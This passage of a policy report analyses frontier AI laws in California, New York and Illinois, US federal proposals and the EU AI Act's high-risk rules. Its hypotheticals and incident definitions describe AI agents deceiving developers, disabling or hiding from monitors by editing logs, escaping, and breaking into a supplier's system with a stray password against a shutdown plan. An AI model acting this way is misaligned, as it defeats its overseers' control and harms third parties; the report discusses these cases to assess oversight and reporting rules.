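SB 53 covers the internal use of frontier models as well as their release. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

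This gives a government office some view of models that the public may not know exist. The view is limited because the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law doesn't let the office inspect the model or question the people who use it. The duty also covers "any" assessment, so a company that does little assessment will have little to send. The company's framework has to explain how it assesses internal risks, which should ensure that it does some assessment, but the law doesn't say how often or how thoroughly.

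### Critical safety incidents

The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. The examples in the second column are invented.

| What counts | What doesn't |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them out, and this results in death or bodily injury | A thief copies the weights, and nobody has been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An agent's cyberattack does $300 million of damage and injures nobody |
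| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | An escaped agent deletes another company's files |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deceives its developer in a test built to provoke deception, or deceives only a customer |

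Only the last kind of incident can occur without harm, so it is the law's only provision for near misses. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it doesn't apply if engineers are testing a model's programming skill and it secretly disables their monitor. The definition applies whether or not the model has been released, and a report has to state whether the incident involved internal use. It is less clear whether the definition applies early in a training run. A company that plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer on the first day, but a lawyer could argue that its model isn't a frontier model until the count passes 10^26.

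SB 53 would not require a report on the invented agent that logged in to a supplier's system with a password from an old email and downloaded the customer list, even though the company's own plan called for a complete shutdown. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. If the agent had also edited its logs to hide the login from the monitor, the fourth definition might apply. The company itself would then have to decide whether its product's deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

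A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. This roughly matches Healey's advice to separate reports that help contain an emergency from reports that help people learn, but the office that tracks AI incidents could learn of the most urgent ones after another authority does. The report to the office needs only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to explain the cause or say what it fixed.

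SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell whoever was harmed. In the hypothetical case, the supplier would learn that the customer list was stolen only if it found evidence in its own logs, another law required notice, or the company chose to tell it.

### Secrecy, whistleblowers and fines

Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' disclosures are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets an annual summary without company names. This secrecy may make companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what a developer told the state with what it told its customers.

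Employees are one of the few sources of information that the company doesn't control. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and quarterly updates to officers and directors. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

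A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility to these employees. An engineer who works on the agent's billing system and finds evidence that the agent has been hiding its logins would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, so "illusion" is somewhat too strong. That law is about violations, however, so it leaves a gap when the engineer sees a serious danger but no law has been broken.

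The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue test, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The fines apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents. A company that hides one serious incident might reasonably fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

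### The first year

The legislature required publication because it found that the safety frameworks major developers had already published voluntarily were too inconsistent to protect the public. The law appears to have made at least some planning public, since Anthropic's compliance framework covers incident response. But Anthropic keeps that framework separate from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so readers also have to work out which of the company's promises the state can enforce.

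Singer and colleagues identify three choices that will shape how well the law works: which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort information about incidents. The level of detail is difficult to set because of the incentive described above. Accepting vague frameworks will leave the attorney general little to enforce, but if officials insist on detail, companies may promise only what they are certain to achieve.

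Sorting the reports is also difficult in practice because the Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer and accept reports from the public, which it may review but doesn't have to. Anyone can report a chatbot's strange behavior, so the office needs a way to find credible warnings among the complaints, and the four short items on the form won't help much. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie study, has since joined the office. Other contributors to the study have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law regulates.

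The public has no official count of incidents yet. The office's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to a State of California schedule. The reporting rule has already missed a prominent case. Pho reported that, according to state officials, the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that people learned of the year's incidents from researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had broken into and government evaluators. The reporting laws also don't reliably lead to an independent investigation.

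The high threshold for reporting incidents is a serious problem for a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. It keeps trivial reports from overwhelming the office, but catastrophes are rare, and the state can learn more from a dozen break-ins that caused little damage than from waiting for one that injures somebody.

### Models below the computation threshold

The other threshold may leave out even more. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

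Under the statute, a model trained with 10^26 or fewer operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 8 × 10^25 and the law doesn't cover the model. If the company then trains the same model for another 3 × 10^25 operations to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is covered. If it had instead started from scratch with a more efficient method, it might have produced an equally good model below the threshold.

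Kaplan's statement therefore puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models outside the definition only if Anthropic counted computation the way the law does. If it left out reinforcement learning or the training of an earlier model, some of them could be inside. The text also doesn't mention computation used to have one model write training material for another, so a developer could argue that this doesn't count.

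Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and "most" implies that there were others. But nearly all of the duties apply to frontier models. For a model below 10^26, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report, send the state a summary of internal risks, or report a critical safety incident, although the law encourages it to report incidents. It can do all of this voluntarily, but the attorney general would have trouble fining it for stopping, except perhaps where its published framework promises to treat smaller models the same way.

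The whistleblower rules are broader because they cover "foundation models" without setting a minimum amount of computation. Their definition of a critical safety incident also includes a theft of weights that damages only property. So a member of Anthropic's safety staff could have legal protection for warning the attorney general about a model that the company had no duty to report on.

Computation is a practical test because a company can usually estimate it before training starts, and a single number is less open to dispute than a judgment about dangerous capabilities. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of capability, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 8 × 10^25, and the law no longer covers it even though it is no safer. Kaplan wrote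 that such algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

Outsiders can't easily check the number either. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. A journalist relying on those estimates would have assumed that the law covered models it doesn't.

The legislature expected the definition to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it, but cannot change it itself. The department has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether others can verify it. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would lower the threshold to 10^25. That would cover any Claude model between the two figures, but progress in training methods would gradually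 make the new threshold less effective too. A more durable rule might use computation to decide which companies are covered and then apply to all of their most capable models.

### Disclosure or self-regulation

John Bailey argues for a light law in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He contends that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start, and that it holds developers to their own safety commitments. A company can revise its framework in a month, while the legislature may need a year to revise a statute. The 10^26 threshold is good evidence for Bailey's view because it is one of the few precise technical rules in SB 53 and was out of date within a year. If the legislature had also specified which tests to run and what scores were safe, those rules might have become outdated just as quickly.

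Critics reply that a law like this lets companies set the standard by which the state judges them. A developer that fully complies with its own weak framework can be taking greater risks than one that breaks a demanding framework. Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. It is hard to say whether that bill would have prevented the breaches of 2026, but its requirements for an annual audit and a working means of shutdown would at least have given the state something to check besides the company's own account.

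By the autumn of 2026 Newsom had moved much closer to this view. In his September order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked for advice on placing independent auditors inside AI companies, having outsiders verify frameworks and transparency reports, requiring a "kill switch", and counting a range of loss-of-control incidents as critical safety incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

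The governor's office released the resulting recommendations in November with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to contain and shut down their models. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power meant for cases where a company refuses to act.

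AB 1 would turn much of this into law. Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the rules to more companies and to the development of models. Mowshowitz supports the bill and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

Disclosure still has a purpose despite these changes, because an auditor needs a written framework to audit, and a shutdown order is more likely to work if the company has already planned for one. But the changes suggest that California passed rules requiring disclosure well before it passed rules for verifying what companies disclose. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a system for approving independent organizations to assess AI models, but the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria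 for them to apply.

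## New York, Illinois and proposals for federal law

New York and Illinois have modeled laws on California's SB 53. These laws use the same definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident, so they also leave out models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer and most break-ins that injure nobody. The main changes are a shorter reporting deadline in both states and an annual check by an outside auditor in Illinois.

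### New York's shorter deadline

New York's original bill was stricter than the final law, with annual safety reviews and fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large developers to review their own safety frameworks at least once a year, as California does, and caps fines at $1 million and $3 million for first and later offenses.

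Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation open. If engineers have good evidence at noon on Monday that a model has been deceiving them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, the report is due at noon on Thursday, even if nobody can explain the behavior yet.

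The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for. Every two years, these developers must file a statement naming their main owners and three people the state can contact. A company that doesn't file can't legally develop or operate a frontier model in New York, although the fine is only $1,000 a day.

New York also requires slightly more in a company's safety framework. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" incident response, while New York requires it to explain "in detail" how it "handles" this. A paragraph about convening a team and taking proportionate action might not be enough in New York. The new office can also write rules, and the statute mentions "sharing plans and protocols" among the further requirements the office may consider. The phrase is ambiguous, but it might allow the office to ask for a developer's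 contingency plan without a new law. New York left out California's protection for whistleblowers.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first in the country to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

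| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
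| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| State's first annual report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't tie the fee to the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses whether the senior staff in charge have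 the power to carry out the framework.

An audit would help with a plan like the one for the invented company's agent, because the auditor could check the logs to see whether staff met the framework's time limits. The auditor would have much less to check if the framework were vague, since the audit tests compliance and not the quality of the framework. The audit also doesn't cover the part of the law on reporting incidents to the state.

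Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy but have no right under the law to the full report, so an auditor may learn about a weakness that they can't read about.

### Open models and agents

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University argue that New York monitors the wrong things. They say a computation threshold can't account for agents, whose danger depends on how freely they act, which tools they have and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that could change its strategy as it spread.

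Open models create a second gap, because the developer can't see what happens to copies on other people's machines. Suppose a payroll firm downloads an open model and uses it to build an agent, which then breaks into a supplier's system. The model's developer may never find out. The payroll firm isn't a frontier developer, so the RAISE Act doesn't require it to report anything, however bad the damage. Matias and Zhang propose extending incident reporting along the whole supply chain and making reports easier to file.

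Their summary of the RAISE Act says it requires regular audits, which the final text doesn't, but this doesn't weaken the objection. The harder problem is practical, because a rule based on autonomy and tools could cover thousands of small businesses, and an office that expects to hear from a handful of developers would need many more staff to read the reports. The office might start with agents that can move money or change other companies' systems.

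### An evaluation that can't stop a release

Federal law requires less than any of the three states. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and that every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there has been no leak, no harm to consumers and no effect on investors.

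OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. Two weeks later, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). According to Khan, the blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI could recommend precautions but couldn't block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

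Suppose the deadline is 45 days. If CAISI reports on day 40 that the invented company's agent can get past its monitors, the company can still release the agent the next day, as long as it publishes the warning and its reply. If CAISI needs 60 days because three companies submitted models in the same month, the agent can go on sale on day 46, before CAISI has finished testing it.

Khan's main criticism is that this rule grants permission automatically when CAISI runs late, which is most likely when it is busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and the center would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Publicity and lawsuits might be enough to discipline a company over most faults, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of granting permission automatically.

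OpenAI didn't want a single institution to be the gatekeeper, and Khan accepts this concern as legitimate. An office with a veto and no deadline could hold up a harmless model for months. A fixed extension would mostly solve that problem, since the company would still know the latest date it could release the model. But an extension wouldn't help when CAISI finishes on time and finds something serious.

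The blueprint is also weak on incidents before deployment. Its duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", so an agent's escape during testing might not have to be reported. OpenAI also proposed periodic outside assessments of highly capable models in internal use, but these might come months after an incident.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*).

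The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fixes several weaknesses in SB 53. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Because it counts spending as well as revenue, a well-funded laboratory with few customers would be less likely to avoid regulation. The bill also drops the requirement that someone be hurt before a theft of model weights or a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident. The hypothetical case of the agent that logged in to a supplier's system might well be reportable, depending on how officials interpret "loss of control".

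Companies would also have less freedom to write their own rules. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage, and large developers would need an annual audit.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The Illinois auditor doesn't make that judgment. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This test is permissive for a very useful model, because large benefits can justify a large risk.

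Under the emergency procedure described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. A final order requires a written finding, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the government must justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

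These orders can cover development and internal use as well as release, so the government could act before a dangerous model went on sale. But they apply only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines much as California does. They wouldn't cover an agent that steals one supplier's customer list, so the company would still have to rely on its own plan.

The bill keeps California's 10^26 threshold, which the Under Secretary could raise by regulation but not lower. That is backwards if better training methods keep moving capable models below the threshold, because only Congress could lower it to cover them.

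### Power to block training

Anthropic published its own federal framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extended the idea to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his proposal, frontier laboratories would carry out mandatory risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

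Without the waiting period, a company could use a new model internally for months, letting it write code and run experiments for its successor, before anyone outside had examined it. A test before release wouldn't prevent this. A wait of two or three months would give evaluators time to find problems while the model's influence was still limited, and give the company time to rehearse a shutdown.

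David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. Khan raises a similar concern that OpenAI's blueprint could make start-ups pay for audits and evaluations just as they become serious competitors. Developers would also help design the tests that define what counts as dangerous.

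The concern about who writes the details is fair, but the charge is less convincing against the whole plan. A power to block training would apply to Anthropic's own models, and the company would lose a lot if the government used it. Congress could also protect start-ups by applying the most expensive rules only to the biggest spenders, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Senators have been considering similar powers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harm. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with a role for federal testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

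### The national security case

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 paper by Alejandro Ortega of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, proposes a safety case that Ortega calls a national security case. It is a structured argument in which the developer starts with a broad claim, such as that its model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber threat, and divides it into narrower ones. One might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit a flaw in a realistic setting. The developer must support each narrower claim with evidence, for instance from a trial in which people attempt the task with the model's help.

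If a customer without security training later uses the model to break into a company, the claim has failed and the 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts. The government agency that receives the report could then investigate the model, with some access to its inner workings, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega takes this approach from aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens, where authorities also investigate events that hurt nobody.

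The main advantage of Ortega's regime is that developers have to decide before release what would prove their claims wrong, which is a large part of writing a contingency plan. Each claim can have its own warning sign and response. The weakness is that a company that claims less will have fewer incidents to report, so someone independent would have to decide whether the claims are strong enough. The regime also focuses on publicly available models, though Ortega notes that companies could write cases for internal models too.

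### Who could check a developer's plan

Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act depend on auditors who are hard to find. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected in June that nobody had the infrastructure to audit AI companies credibly. Khan agrees that there are hardly any qualified auditors and points out that the company being audited would choose and pay them. Khan thinks government staff might be able to start sooner and be more independent, since they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

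The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem of payment. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had already identified the flaw and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix. This gives verifiers a reason to document the problems they find.

Two companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organizations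 publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor inside the company can learn things that an annual auditor would probably miss. For example, an assessor who is present during an incident can see whether the duty lead stops the agent on their own authority or calls an executive first. But these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies decide whom to admit. A delay in the report could also matter a great deal if it describes a weakness in a model that customers are already using.

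In each arrangement the company has some control over what the public reads. Khan suggests that companies file full versions of their transparency reports confidentially with a regulator, and that someone be appointed to settle disputes over redactions. The regulator would then know what the company had removed. The same approach would work for audits.

### States or Congress

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

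In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the Center for American Progress reported that House Republican leaders were considering preemption again that November. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

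Supporters of a single national law say that companies can't keep up with 50 legislatures. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 enacted laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law is useful only if it replaces these differing state laws. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that states were importing European-style regulation and that this would harm national security and economic growth.

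The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* finds that state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 show a growing consensus, which could become a template for Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds a broadly shared approach, but warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

For frontier models, the patchwork argument is fairly weak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template. A company can mostly satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point, which would mean reporting every incident within 72 hours and commissioning one audit a year. The extra forms are a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for the many other state AI laws, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those in place.

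The better argument for a federal law is that the federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and hackers that states lack, and that one national order to suspend a model would be much simpler than three state orders. Neither advantage requires Congress to override the state laws, although a company would reasonably object to answering to four regulators about the same incident.

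Khan warns that Congress could preempt working state laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the state laws stopped applying at enactment, a company could spend most of that year with no legal duty to follow any framework. Preemption would probably also block the outside auditors that California's AB 1 would place in AI companies.

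Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when the equivalent federal one is in operation. New York and Illinois already allow for this. New York's office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and a company that follows the federal rule then sends the state a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

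## The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems

Unlike the US laws on frontier models, the EU's AI Act also covers much simpler software. Suppose a small Dutch company sells a program that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to choose 50 of 1,000 applicants for interviews. The program could run on a laptop and will never help anyone build a weapon, but it might rank women at the bottom for years before anyone notices.

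The Act calls the Dutch company the provider and the supermarket chain the deployer. It gives both a long list of duties, most of which the EU has postponed until December 2027.

### How a system becomes high-risk

An annex to the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of such a use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this software can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the decision, as long as its output heavily influences which candidates advance, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The guidelines also cover the hiring of freelancers and platform workers, according to *Employment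 Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. They aren't binding, and the Commission presented the draft in May 2026, more than three months late, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition, allows this for a system that does one of four things:

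- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment;
- prepares material for someone else's assessment.

A program that only converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify for the exemption, but the ranking program can't. It profiles people by predicting how well they will do a job, and the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

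A provider decides itself whether its system is exempt, but it must document its assessment and register the system before selling it. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final amending law known as the digital omnibus, keeps the requirement but no longer makes the provider summarize its reasons for claiming the exemption. The public can see which exemption a provider claims but not why, although national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

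The other route to high-risk status is product safety law. It applies when an AI system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. The omnibus narrowed this route. The route would normally exclude software that schedules an elevator to reduce waiting times, but would cover software that keeps the doors from closing on someone. Machinery will get its own AI requirements under separate legislation.

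### What the provider owes before sale

The Dutch company must first set up a risk management process that runs for as long as the program is in use. It must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the program against measures it has chosen in advance. It might decide, for example, that women must reach the shortlist at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified men, then run 10,000 old applications through the program. The Act doesn't set the percentage. The company must also examine its training data for bias, and it may use sensitive information such as ethnicity for this if nothing else will work.

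The technical documentation for a high-risk AI system has to explain how the system works, what data went into it and how it performed in tests. The system must keep automatic logs so that someone can later establish, for example, which version scored an application and when. The buyer gets instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the supervision it needs.

The program must be designed for human oversight. A recruiter must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse a score, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. The recruiter also needs to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. This bias matters in hiring because a recruiter who reads only the top 50 applications will miss a good candidate ranked 700th.

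Finally, the company carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the program complies, and registers the program in an EU database. The company assesses the ranking program itself, because among the listed uses only biometric systems can require an outside inspector. Its incentive to do this properly comes mainly from possible later inspections and from fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, with lower limits for smaller companies.

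### Which documents the public can see

| Document | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including risk management and test results | Authorities on request |
| Logs | The provider or employer that holds them; authorities on request |
| Instructions for use | The buyer, and the public through the EU database |
| Declaration of conformity | The public, through the database |
| Database entry, with the program's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic | The public |
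| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Authorities; the public gets a summary if the user is a public body |
| Serious incident reports | Authorities |

The instructions are probably the most useful document for an outsider, because they must describe known circumstances in which the system could cause harm. Only the company and the authorities hold the test results behind that description. Some database entries are also hidden from the public, since police and migration systems go into a restricted part of the database and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

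### What the employer owes

The supermarket chain must follow the instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to overrule the program, monitor how it performs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the program to help make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the program's role. If the chain has reason to think the program poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

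Some users must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organization that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the same program to hire nurses would have to say who might be harmed, how staff would supervise the program, and what the hospital would do if the harm occurred. The supermarket chain would not have to do this, although a woman whom the program wrongly rejected would be harmed just as much by either employer.

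### Reporting serious incidents

After sale, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on the market. An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's in some respects, since illegal discrimination by the ranking program counts even though nobody is physically hurt. But the rules probably wouldn't cover the agent in the earlier example at all, which broke into a supplier's system with a stray password, because general office work isn't a listed high-risk use.

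*Article 73*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permitted dates depend on the harm:

| Kind of incident | Latest report after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure disruption, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
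| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of the law that harms people in several EU countries. If the supermarket chain tells the Dutch company on March 6, 2028, that the program has been illegally marking down women, the company's report is due no later than March 21. The deadline might be March 8 if the company sells the same version in four countries. The company can send an incomplete report first and the rest later, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern that early deadlines produce guesses. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the Dutch company had also developed the general-purpose model underneath its program, the report would go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

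It is harder to say when the company has "learned of" discrimination than when it has learned of a death. If the program shortlists 40 of 500 men (8%) and 10 of 500 women (2%), the gap is alarming. But the company might argue that more of the men had relevant experience, and a court could take years to decide whether anyone broke the law. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly as a key problem.

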